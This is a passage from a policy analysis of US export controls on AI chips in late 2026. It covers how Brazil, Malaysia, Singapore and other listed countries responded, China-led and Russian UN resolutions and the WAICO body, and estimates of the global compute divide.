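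The public project most exposed to the rule is an AI supercomputer that Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing is to run, and which may need thousands of advanced processors. Queiroz (2026), in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*, reported in October that the organisers had postponed the choice of supplier for the R$959 million contract from 8 October to 4 November. This moved the decision past the presidential run-off of 25 October, raising worries that a new president might reconsider the project. Lula won, but BIS filed its rule twelve days after the new date for opening bids. The rule treats public institutions in Brazil the same as private buyers.

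The Brazilian government could therefore have the money and a chosen supplier and still lack permission to take delivery. The machine is meant to reduce Brazil's dependence on foreign computing, so needing an American licence for it is embarrassing in itself. The practical damage is less certain, because the rule does not mention the project, and whether the project needs a licence depends on the processors the laboratory selects. BIS would also struggle to portray a national laboratory as a front for Chinese buyers. Delay, or conditions on use like those India accepted for its Cray, seems more likely than refusal.

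Igor Lucena, an economist at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian research institution, was far more alarmed. In an interview reported in *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump* (Galão, 2026), Lucena said this could be one of the harshest sanctions the United States had ever imposed on Brazil. Lucena reasoned that Brazil can't make the most advanced chips and would struggle to buy them elsewhere, so it would be confined to AI of low and medium complexity. That would follow if BIS routinely refused licences, but it is too early to know whether it will. By comparison, the 50% tariff that the Trump administration put on many Brazilian goods in 2025 cost exporters money at once.

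Lucena also suggested that Trump's officials were indirectly punishing Brazil for its regulation of large technology companies and its government's criticism of the United States. This would explain Brazil's odd presence on a list of South-East Asian data-centre hubs. But it remains conjecture, made plausible by BIS's failure to explain the choice.

Some Brazilian critics blamed their own country. Aragon (2026), in *Brasil na mira da guerra dos chips*, an opinion article for the news site Jornal GGN, wrote that Brazil had known its vulnerabilities but had built no protection against them by the time of the American decision.

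Brazil may already be responding in practice. Machado da Costa's *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* (2026) reported on 3 December that Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, had finished testing equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and was negotiating its installation in the government's digital infrastructure. Chinese suppliers were already gaining ground in Brazil before the rule, so the negotiations are not clear evidence of retaliation. On the morning of 16 November, C-Level Folha's *IA chinesa avança no Brasil com preço da nuvem 40% menor* (2026) described Chinese cloud companies undercutting American ones whose prices were rising, and a large contract between Huawei and Lula's government. The rule gives officials who already preferred the cheaper supplier a second argument for it. However, BIS warned in May 2025 that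 using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could itself breach US export controls.

### Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia

Malaysia had tried to avoid being listed. In July 2025, soon after Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was drafting chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand, the Malaysian trade ministry began requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips. BIS still put Malaysia on the list sixteen months later.

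The Malaysian government first responded to the new rule by seeking clarification. Speaking in Shenzhen, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked about the licensing requirements and the terms on which data centres could serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Those terms matter a great deal to Malaysia because many of its operators make their money by renting computers to foreign companies. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) quotes Johari as saying, before he had received answers, that operators should comply. It puts investment in the country's data centres since 2021 at nearly US$100 billion. The ministry would notify 117 approved projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements, Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US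 clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported.

The next day a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports*). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls from local business for guidance and support with the stricter licensing.

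On 1 December Johari came closer to a complaint. "How do they expect us to enforce if we don't even know" who is importing the chips, he asked parliament, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysian customs and regulators lacked complete records of Nvidia's local customers, and Johari had asked Washington for a list. The 2025 permit evidently did not solve this problem, since it applies to chips leaving the country. The objection is fair, because the United States expects Malaysia to police a trade that American sellers know much better than Malaysian officials do. It is also easy to meet, since BIS could require exporters to name their customers and pass the names on.

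Washington's case against Malaysia is more specific than its case against Brazil. In November the US government blacklisted Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, and six affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia hardware to China. Malaysia told its operators not to do any business with the seven companies, including hosting them or leasing them capacity. These suspicions about a few companies do not show that a typical Malaysian buyer is a risk, but they are the sort of evidence that Shekhar asked for in 2025.

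Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim stated Malaysia's one firm objection, which was to any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he told Trump this at a meeting in Manila, but said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips American companies produce in Malaysia be exported only to the United States.

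Neither condition appears in the November rule, which covers advanced chips going into Malaysia and computing power sold to Chinese companies. Anwar may have been responding to demands from the wider trade negotiations, since he referred to existing agreements with the United States. As a response to the chip rule, his refusal causes Washington little trouble, because Chinese companies can still build ordinary chip factories in Malaysia. They stand to lose rented time on Nvidia hardware, and Anwar expressed concern about that but did not say what he would refuse to accept.

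Anwar justified the concession to American companies by comparing it to a Saudi investor in Malaysia's oil industry, who might insist on sending the oil to Saudi Arabia for processing. He told parliament that "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, and mentioned a Google project worth US$15 billion. Cardoso and Faletto offered a similar argument as a diagnosis, whereas Anwar presented the concession as a reasonable trade-off.

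Thailand and Indonesia face the same licence requirement. In Thailand's case, Washington has at least some reason for suspicion, because a blacklisted Megaspeed affiliate is present there. Galão reports that Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, a market research company, told Reuters that the regulatory burden had shifted from chip makers to cloud providers. Operators in Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore would now have to know what their customers were running, whatever their governments say about the rule.

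### Singapore

Singapore's digital and trade ministries first said in a joint statement that they were studying the details, AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported on the morning after the announcement. Later that day, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, told a conference in San Francisco that Singapore would work to ensure "trusted access" to critical AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses. According to Ng's *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (2026), Teo carefully played down any quarrel with Washington, saying that the relationship covered a "whole range of areas" and should not be judged by one part at one moment.

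Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the same day. The two sides agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for continued access to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Neither government has yet announced an exemption.

In return, the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was willing to facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore, Tham (2026) reports in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. BIS had already inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed in June 2025, after Singapore's police and customs had opened their own investigation. Wong also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would act against businesses that used the country to get round them. He was volunteering to let American officials inspect private companies on foreign soil, which India had resisted in the Cray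 negotiations of the 1980s.

Wong expected some effect on transshipment but said "we can manage that impact". He had reason to be calm, because little of the trade booked in Singapore takes place there. Nvidia attributed 22% of its global revenue to Singapore, but according to 2025 figures only 1% of its chips were in use there. Most of the others went straight to buyers elsewhere. Wong was concerned about the chips that local companies and data centres use, which "trusted access" would protect.

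The sharpest official criticism concerned a related matter, American cooperation with investigations. The home affairs ministry of Singapore, which Washington lists as a diversion risk, said that the US Department of Justice and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving Super Micro, an American server maker.

The mild approach has brought some reward. BIS had listed Singapore as a risk only two weeks earlier, but by 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, was praising the country's cooperation and suggesting that it could shape the standard for trusted AI data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). If Singapore gets special terms, the other four countries can ask for the same, but they will have lost the member of the group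 that Washington trusts most.

### Commentators in countries with less at stake

Newspaper and magazine writers have objected to more than the licence requirement. Ahmad in Pakistan, Khalid in South Africa and Revista Opera in Brazil would all still object if BIS approved every licence application within a week.

These writers also disagree with one another. If Khalid is right that the controls are failing, the controls cannot also be the main thing keeping poor countries dependent. Ahmad's worry about ownership would remain even if every export control were repealed, since most developing countries could not afford a large data centre without foreign investors. Quoting such articles together as one "Global South position" is misleading.

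The strength of the language also has little to do with how far the law reaches. Most South African buyers need no licence, yet Khalid's "partition" is a stronger word than any that Singapore's or Malaysia's leaders used about the rule. A columnist can write about the principle and what Washington might do next, while ministers have to deal with the existing rule. A South African trade minister has little reason to risk goodwill by contesting a licence that most local companies don't need.

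### Why do ministers speak more softly?

These governments are cautious in their criticism partly because BIS decides on licences for their countries' data centres and may penalise governments that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States is worth RM233 billion, according to The News International, which is too much for Anwar to risk over a choice of words. The rule is also still open for public comment, so governments can still seek changes.

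Fear of Washington does not fully explain these governments' caution over the chip rule. In a video message on 30 November, Prime Minister Wong called American claims about Singapore's trade "misguided and wrong" and said that Singapore would not give up its ability to set its own economic policies in return for a lower tariff (Subhani, 2026, *US claims of Singapore's excess capacity are 'misguided and wrong'*). Observers quoted in CNA's *Direct, firm, assertive* (2026) attributed his sharper tone to the United States' targeting of Singapore's domestic policies. The chip rule does not require Singapore to change those policies, and Wong evidently regards it as a matter between a supplier and its customers. Lula's government has also quarrelled publicly with Trump, so its caution over chips probably reflects uncertainty about the rule's effects as much as timidity.

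Singapore and Malaysia also have different aims from the critics. They earn money by housing other people's computers, and their ministers want that business to continue with American chips and, if possible, Chinese customers. Critics who regard foreign-owned data centres as digital colonialism are attacking an industry these governments have spent years attracting. The reports about Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, have also put both governments on the defensive. If Singapore demanded evidence of diversion, as Brazil can, it would invite discussion of that company.

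Malaysia and Singapore have cooperated with the controls, but neither government argued that the United States is right to keep advanced chips from China. Malaysia has told companies to obey American rules and asked for help enforcing them, though Anwar insisted that Chinese companies remain welcome. Wong appealed to the rule of law and to Singapore's reputation as a trusted business hub. Shekhar, who called the 2025 rule paranoid, came closer to defending the policy than either government, accepting that Washington had understandable reasons to restrict countries that did not share its commitment to democracy and human rights.

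## What have the UN and China-led initiatives asked for?

A country that criticises American chip policy on its own may suffer for it. At the United Nations, it can support a critical resolution along with a hundred others. The General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote, and its resolutions on such matters are not binding. Poor countries can therefore use them to state grievances at little risk, and the resolutions are fairly good evidence of which grievances these countries share.

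China has sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on two subjects relevant to chips. Its resolution on AI capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, institutions and infrastructure, passed without opposition and does not mention chips. Its resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology object to export restrictions and have drawn divided votes since 2021. None of the texts the Assembly adopted on either subject between 2021 and 2024 contains the words "apartheid" or "colonialism".

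### The capacity-building resolution of July 2024

On 1 July 2024 Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, introduced the draft of *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which became UN General Assembly resolution 78/311. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The General Assembly adopted it the same day without a vote, so there is no record of any country, including the United States, voting against it.

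In the preamble, the Assembly worries that AI divides are widening and that developing countries will fall further behind. It points mainly to poor connectivity and a shortage of education and expertise. It comes nearer to the chip dispute when it warns that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI development and global cooperation. Chinese diplomats often describe American sanctions in such terms, but the warning doesn't name any action or country, so a government that considers its export controls lawful can accept it.

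The Assembly's requests are mild. It encourages member states to include AI in their development plans and invest in it. It asks richer countries to share knowledge, train people, set up joint laboratories and capacity-building centres, and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner of a technology refuse. It also asks states to widen access to infrastructure and to consider the benefits and risks of open-source AI. The Assembly wants more financing for these measures but sets no amount, and it expects UN agencies to help with their existing resources. It set a deadline only for the Secretary-General, who was to report two sessions later on the difficulties developing countries face.

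Paragraph 6 could be the most useful to critics of the chip controls. In it, the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" across the life cycle of AI systems, whose stages the preamble lists as including sale and procurement. A Brazilian company could therefore cite the paragraph to argue against the November 2026 rule's exemption for American-owned buyers.

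The argument is respectable but far from conclusive. The Assembly did not mention chips, computing power or export controls, and a chip is only a component of an AI system. Paragraph 6 applies to "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, so a supplier with security doubts can say that this condition has not been met. The Assembly also limited the resolution to the non-military domain, while BIS justifies its controls largely by military uses. The Assembly gave no test for telling discrimination from a legitimate difference in treatment. An American trade official could quote the same paragraph against Chinese rules that favour Chinese suppliers. This breadth probably helped the draft pass unopposed, but it also makes the paragraph nearly useless for deciding whether a particular licence requirement is fair.

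The preamble contains a more ambitious idea, that member states should have "equal opportunities" to design and develop AI as well as to use it. A country whose citizens can all use an American chatbot may still lack the opportunity to design or develop AI. The Assembly did not say what a state would have to do to provide these opportunities. The South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, accurately described the resolution's purpose as cooperation on capacity-building and AI that is ethical, equitable and beneficial, which falls far short of a demand for chips.

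### The American resolution of March 2024

The United States had led an earlier resolution, 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024, also without a vote. More than 120 other states backed it, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, by the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA).

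The two resolutions have much in common and differ mostly in emphasis. In both, the Assembly resolves to bridge AI divides between and within countries, and in July it reaffirmed the March text and reused its phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". The American representative spoke of the existential challenges AI poses when introducing the March draft, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. In that resolution, the Assembly stressed human rights throughout the design and use of AI and encouraged states to develop regulatory and governance frameworks, as the IISD, a sustainable development institute, noted. China's draft gave more space to training, technology transfer and the needs of developing countries.

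Neither resolution changed American export policy. The licence requirements of 2023 already covered many developing countries when the Assembly adopted the first resolution, and BIS published its three tiers six months after the second. This was awkward for the United States, which had let a call for non-discrimination pass without a vote, but the wording was too vague for anyone to show a breach.

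### The resolutions on peaceful uses

China's other series is older and blunter. It began in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, and led to resolution 76/234, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, in December 2021. BIS issued its first AI chip controls ten months later, so the series cannot have started as a reply to them. However, the United States had already restricted chip supplies to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei.

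The resolution takes its central idea from arms control treaties. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that renounced nuclear weapons were promised the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons contain similar promises. In 2021 the Assembly spoke of an "inalienable right of all States" to such an exchange for peaceful purposes in general, not only in the fields those treaties cover.

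That extension makes the series relevant to AI, but it is also weak, because the treaty right was part of a bargain. Non-nuclear states gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and in return they could expect help with reactors. No comparable treaty exists for AI, so no state has promised to forgo dangerous uses of AI chips in exchange for a supply of them. Critics might answer that poor countries would gladly sign one, but Jaswant Singh's complaint about "nuclear apartheid" was that the nuclear bargain itself had been unequal.

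The Assembly adopted a second version, resolution 77/96 (2022), in December 2022 and a third, resolution 79/80 (2024), in December 2024. The changes in wording are worth following:

| Resolution | Complaint about exports | What arrangements to control exports should do |
|---|---|---|
| 76/234 (2021) | "Undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persist | Be transparent, admit all states, and impose no restrictions on peaceful goods that developing countries need |
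| 77/96 (2022) | The same | The same |
| 79/80 (2024) | "Undue and increasing restrictions" affect member states, especially developing countries, and include unlawful unilateral coercive measures | Be transparent and inclusive within their mandates, and impose no *undue* restrictions on such goods |

By 2024 the complaint had become sharper but the demand weaker. The complaint now covered measures that one state imposes alone, a much better description of American chip controls than the earlier texts gave. It also covered restrictions on exports to any member state, whereas the first two versions had covered only exports to developing countries. That brought in Russia, which sponsored every draft whose sponsors are known. In 2021 and 2022 the Assembly had asked for control arrangements that were open to every state and did not restrict goods that developing countries need. In 2024 it asked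 only that restrictions not be undue. Perhaps the sponsors gave up the stronger demand to win votes.

In all three resolutions, the Assembly urges governments "not to maintain any restrictions incompatible with the obligations undertaken". This refers to obligations a state has already accepted, and no treaty obliges the United States to sell anyone a GPU, so Washington can keep its licence requirements and maintain that it complies. The most practical outcome came from the first resolution, which had the Secretary-General ask governments for their views, including which restrictions they considered undue. The United Nations published the replies in a 78-page report in 2022. Two years later the Assembly was still asking members to continue the dialogue, though it now suggested they might draw up guiding principles.

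The resolutions have come every two years since 2022, so there was none in 2025. The First Committee approved the draft of the fourth on 31 October 2026, Beijing time, and the full Assembly adopted it this week, on 4 December. In *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), a report on the committee stage by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning describes the text in terms that would largely fit its predecessors. The resolution calls on states to avoid restrictive measures that conflict with their international obligations.

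The ministry now states its aims more explicitly than the earlier resolutions did. Guo Jiakun, another spokesman, welcomed the adoption and pointed to AI's rapid development and a widening technological gap between North and South. 万 and 曹 (2026) report for Xinhua, in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, that Guo then condemned the abuse of export controls and the building of a "sci-tech iron curtain". Although Resolution 79/80 does not name AI, China's diplomats now present the series as largely about it.

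### How many countries support the complaint?

Guo said that the resolution had again passed with a high vote, but the Xinhua report gives no figures. The first vote was not especially high when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 76/234 in December 2021, by 78 votes to 53 with 32 abstentions. More members voted against or abstained than voted in favour, and another 30 did not take part. Disarmament resolutions can get far more support. In December 2024, according to the United Nations, 167 states voted for a new text on weapons of mass destruction in outer space and four voted against it.

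The sponsors are also a narrow group. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) named 27 sponsors of the first draft, including China. The UN General Assembly's entry for the 2024 draft lists 28. They include several states under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Cuba, along with many small African countries and a few from the Pacific. Nigeria and Rwanda joined in 2024, while Algeria, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan were no longer sponsors. India and South Africa sponsored neither draft, nor did Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026.

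A country may vote for a resolution without sponsoring it, so these lists understate the support. Still, fewer than thirty governments put their names to a Chinese text complaining about export restrictions, while China's capacity-building resolution, which asked for help with AI, had more than 140 co-sponsors. Some of the other governments may have agreed with the complaint but preferred not to annoy the United States. India had another reason to hold back, because it has been a member since 2016 of the missile technology regime, one of the arrangements the resolutions criticise.

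In a third vote, in late November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI in development, and supports a scientific panel and a global dialogue that the Assembly had already created. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, described it in more combative terms, saying that its supporters were states that wanted to build their digital future without dictation from certain countries and corporations, and that AI must not become the monopoly of a chosen few. Алешин (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, a report for Russian state media, adds that its drafters called for wider access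 to technology for developing countries.

Delegates' explanations of their votes don't fit a division between the South and the West very well. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence another UN process before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Paraguay voted against too. Mexico voted in favour, but asked for respect for the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue.

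The same committee approved a draft on trade and development by 134 votes to three, so developing countries could produce a much larger majority when they cared to. They did not do so for the Russian text. Cuba did argue, as one would expect from the critics, that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating AI technologies and setting the rules for them, as well as in using them.

### What was promised and what was funded?

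Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because, its delegate said, nobody had secured the resources for developing and least developed countries to participate meaningfully in the second global dialogue on AI governance.

The Assembly set up this dialogue and the scientific panel in August 2025. All member states can take part, and governments held the first session in July 2026. It is a forum for discussion and has no authority over any country's exports. For a small country, the main obstacle to full participation is the cost of flights, hotels and officials who can follow a technical argument. If that money is lacking, the larger sums needed for a shared data centre seem unlikely to be found.

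Zambia is also China's closest partner on this subject at the UN. In December 2024, the two countries founded the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building, an informal caucus of diplomats. They also co-hosted the *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered understanding AI development and sharing its benefits. Such groups help small delegations follow a subject and agree on what to say, but they do not buy hardware. Zambia's abstention shows that a government can work with China on capacity-building and still decline to support a later text from countries friendly to China.

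The UN's high-level advisory body on AI recommended a global fund in September 2024, in a report the General Assembly had been awaiting when it adopted resolution 78/311. Governments and companies would contribute money or computing time, and countries that could not otherwise afford compute, data or models would draw on it. The fund would help a university in Lusaka or Dhaka more than any of the resolutions on peaceful uses, because such a university lacks money rather than export licences. But contributions would be voluntary, and the largest donors would have to be the governments that own most of the world's compute.

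Interest in AI at the UN has grown much faster than the resources to act on it. At the close of the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, its president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had spoken about AI, up from five in 2022. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that more delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights. Rahman asked for AI governance that addresses the needs of developing countries and prevents "a new divide".

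### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in the city, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, and no country had formally announced that it would join until the ceremony. WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), though UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

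The founders include 12 countries from Asia and 10 from Africa, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The others include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil. Caixin Global also names Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Cameroon as founders.

Neither Brazil nor Indonesia had sponsored China's resolutions on export restrictions, but both joined WAICO, a Chinese-led organisation whose declared purpose is cooperation. Four months later, BIS put both on its list of five. BIS has published nothing that connects the listing with WAICO, but governments deciding whether to join may still wonder whether the two are linked.

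Twenty-nine countries joined the World AI Cooperation Organisation on its first day. That is about a fifth of the number that co-sponsored resolution 78/311, but joining an organisation is a bigger step than co-sponsoring a resolution. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes the body as open to all sovereign states, and contrasts a Chinese path of openness and inclusion with an American one of export controls. A government could sign in Shanghai without choosing between the two, and Pakistan, Brazil and Indonesia all still want American chips.

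President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference the day after the signing and presented the organisation as China's answer to the call of the Global South. He also pledged 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years, an average of seven or eight a year for each of roughly 130 countries. Because the figure includes seminars, not every place would train a new engineer. Jason Slater, who leads work on digital transformation and AI at the UN Industrial Development Organization, welcomed the offer as highly aligned with the agency's aims, in remarks that Fudan University relays from Chinese television.

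The offer of training places fits resolution 78/311 well, because the Assembly had named a shortage of skills as a fundamental challenge. It does little about a shortage of chips, since a researcher who learns to train large models in Shanghai will return to the same hardware at home. China's premier, Li Qiang, has said that computing power should be distributed and not hoarded, as Ahmad notes in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*. Whether or not China has chips to spare, that remark is a much weaker commitment than a specific number of training places.

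Speakers at the conference also wanted different things from governance. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University asked for international consensus and for national rules that work together. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, was more worried that rules would arrive too soon, Chen (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* article *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*. Enkhbayar argued that countries first had to be able to seize the opportunities, and said Mongolia was ready to develop AI with other countries, "including China". Mongolia has needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023, but in the remarks Chen quotes, he complained about early regulation and not about licences.

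### The American reply

The United States led a UN resolution on AI under President Biden, but the Trump administration prefers to deal with countries one at a time. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration set out to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology chief, rejected multilateral governance of AI in favour of bilateral deals. This account comes from Ahmad, who is critical of the policy and describes it as Washington deciding, country by country, who gets what.

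Washington instead offers a package of American AI technology to partners that accept its conditions. Its clear advantage over the resolutions and training places described so far is that it includes hardware. A government with money and good relations with Washington could have its GPUs within a year or two. Officials call the result "sovereign" AI. Ahmad objects that Washington grants this sovereignty and can take it back.

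The same article compares the package with Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that accepted oversight. Ahmad means the comparison as a warning about leased knowledge, but American officials could draw a different lesson from it. India's 1974 nuclear test drew on supplies meant for peaceful use, which is a fair reason to attach conditions to the next technology and check that buyers keep them.

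The choice of forum changes who has bargaining power. In the UN General Assembly, Zambia's vote counts as much as that of the United States, but the Assembly cannot supply chips. In bilateral negotiations, the United States can grant access to them, which suits India and Singapore better than countries with less to offer. This helps explain why poorer countries favor the UN, while the United States, which has the most chips, prefers to negotiate bilaterally.

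The American position also has a practical weakness. BIS depends on customs officers and company registries in dozens of countries to stop chips from being diverted to China, but in the forums where these countries' governments meet, the US mostly explains its votes against resolutions. Only Argentina and Israel joined it in voting against the trade and development draft.

### Does China speak for the South?

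Through its diplomacy, China may be voicing a demand that developing countries really have, or it may be seeking their votes in its own dispute with Washington.

There is good evidence that the demand is real and did not start with China. India complained about technology denial in the 1970s and 1980s without any help from China. In September 2023, before either of the AI resolutions, the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, met in Havana and rejected technological monopolies that hold back development. The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Brazil and India, asked in July 2025 for AI governance centred on the UN. This September, 128 delegations chose to talk about AI.

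China also has a clear interest of its own in the peaceful-uses resolutions. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution* (2024), says they aim to protect every member state's right to use science and technology peacefully while dealing properly with proliferation. The principle is fair, but China has lost the most to American export controls, and the ministry's spokespeople link the resolutions to those controls. One of them, Mao, called carrying out the resolutions a priority of the Global Security Initiative, President Xi's programme for a different international security order. China also controls its own exports. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and for several rare earths in 2025, all of which other countries' industries need.

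The measures requested in these texts would benefit different countries. If the United States dropped every restriction on chips for peaceful purposes, China would gain by far the most. Brazil, Malaysia, Pakistan and the embargoed countries would gain something, but Kenya would gain very little because most buyers there already don't need a license. If rich countries instead paid for the training, infrastructure and technical help described in resolution 78/311, Kenya would gain a great deal and China almost nothing except goodwill.

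Sponsorship follows these interests closely. China drafted a capacity-building text that most of the South wanted, so it has some right to say it spoke for them. On export restrictions, it speaks mainly for itself and a few dozen governments, several of which have their own disputes with Washington. The two causes may now move closer together. The five countries on the BIS list had little direct reason to care about the peaceful-uses series when the First Committee approved the latest draft in October, but their companies needed American licences by the time the full Assembly voted on 4 December.

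## How large is the compute divide, and how much of it do the controls explain?

The UN General Assembly warned in 2024 that AI divides were widening, but gave no figures. Researchers have since produced several, all showing an enormous gap between rich and poor countries in chips and data centres, often called the compute divide. American export controls explain a good deal of China's shortage of advanced chips but very little of the shortage in Africa or Latin America, which began before the controls and persists where buyers need no licence. The controls matter more to a few fast-growing countries, above all Malaysia.

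### Counting cloud regions

The best-known map of the divide is in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins. They wanted to know which governments could regulate AI by setting rules for the data centres where companies train it. Neither governments nor companies publish where the chips are, so the researchers counted "cloud regions", which are clusters of linked data centres near a named city. Customers have to choose a region when they rent computing power, and the cloud company's website shows which chips each one offers.

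In October 2023 the three researchers listed every region of six companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They checked each for three generations of Nvidia chip, the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020 and the H100, as well as the slower versions made for China, which they did not find anywhere. There were 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered GPUs. The researchers sorted the world accordingly:

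- **Compute North:** 17 countries with A100s or H100s, the chips best suited to training. Apart from the United States and China there were 15, and India was the only one of these that the researchers placed in the Global South.
- **Compute South:** 13 countries with nothing newer than the V100, which is adequate for running models but slow for training them. They included Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico and South Africa.
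- **Compute Desert:** all the remaining countries, which had no GPUs for rent from these companies. Nearly all of the world's poorer countries were here, along with a few rich ones such as Norway and Qatar.

The United States and China had 49 of the 101 regions with GPUs. Only nine regions offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta told TIME that the labels were just an analogy, and some of the results are odd. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but falls in the Compute South, because the one cloud region there offered only V100s. A country whose GPUs all belong to a university or a local hosting company counts as desert. A region with ten A100s counts as much as one with ten thousand. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked ten experts, some of them from the cloud companies, how the number of chips varied between regions. None would give numbers,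 but they generally agreed that American regions had more of any given chip, so counting chips would probably show a wider gap.

The same researchers repeated the census in 2025, adding three European providers. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had hardware suitable for training. Brazil was the only such country in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Argentina, Chile and Peru had dropped off the list, perhaps because the V100 was by then too old to count. The Decoder reports that American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. An AI cloud region in a developing country is therefore nearly always run by a foreign company.

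### Other measures

The first three rows below come from *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress. The last two come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry.

| What is counted | Date | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the 500 fastest listed supercomputers | June 2025 | High-income countries 97%; middle-income countries other than China and India 1% |
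| Rentable (co-location) data-centre capacity, in megawatts | June 2025 | High-income 77%; upper-middle-income 18%; lower-middle-income 5%; low-income under 0.1% |
| American exports of cloud services, by buyer | 2023 | High-income 84%; upper-middle-income 14%; lower-middle-income 2%; low-income about 0% |
| AI computing power, by the country where the chips ended up | 2022 to October 2026 | United States 72%; China about 10%; all others about 18% |
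| AI computing power owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | End of 2025 | 71% |

All of these measures have faults. Few of the supercomputers were designed for training AI, and Chinese laboratories have largely stopped submitting their machines to the list. China had 32% of the listed systems in a 2023 OECD study, but by June 2025 China and India together had about 11%. The co-location figures include ordinary web hosting but leave out the data centres that Amazon and Google build for themselves. Epoch AI's import shares come closest to measuring AI chips, but they rely on customs records, which miss smuggled chips.

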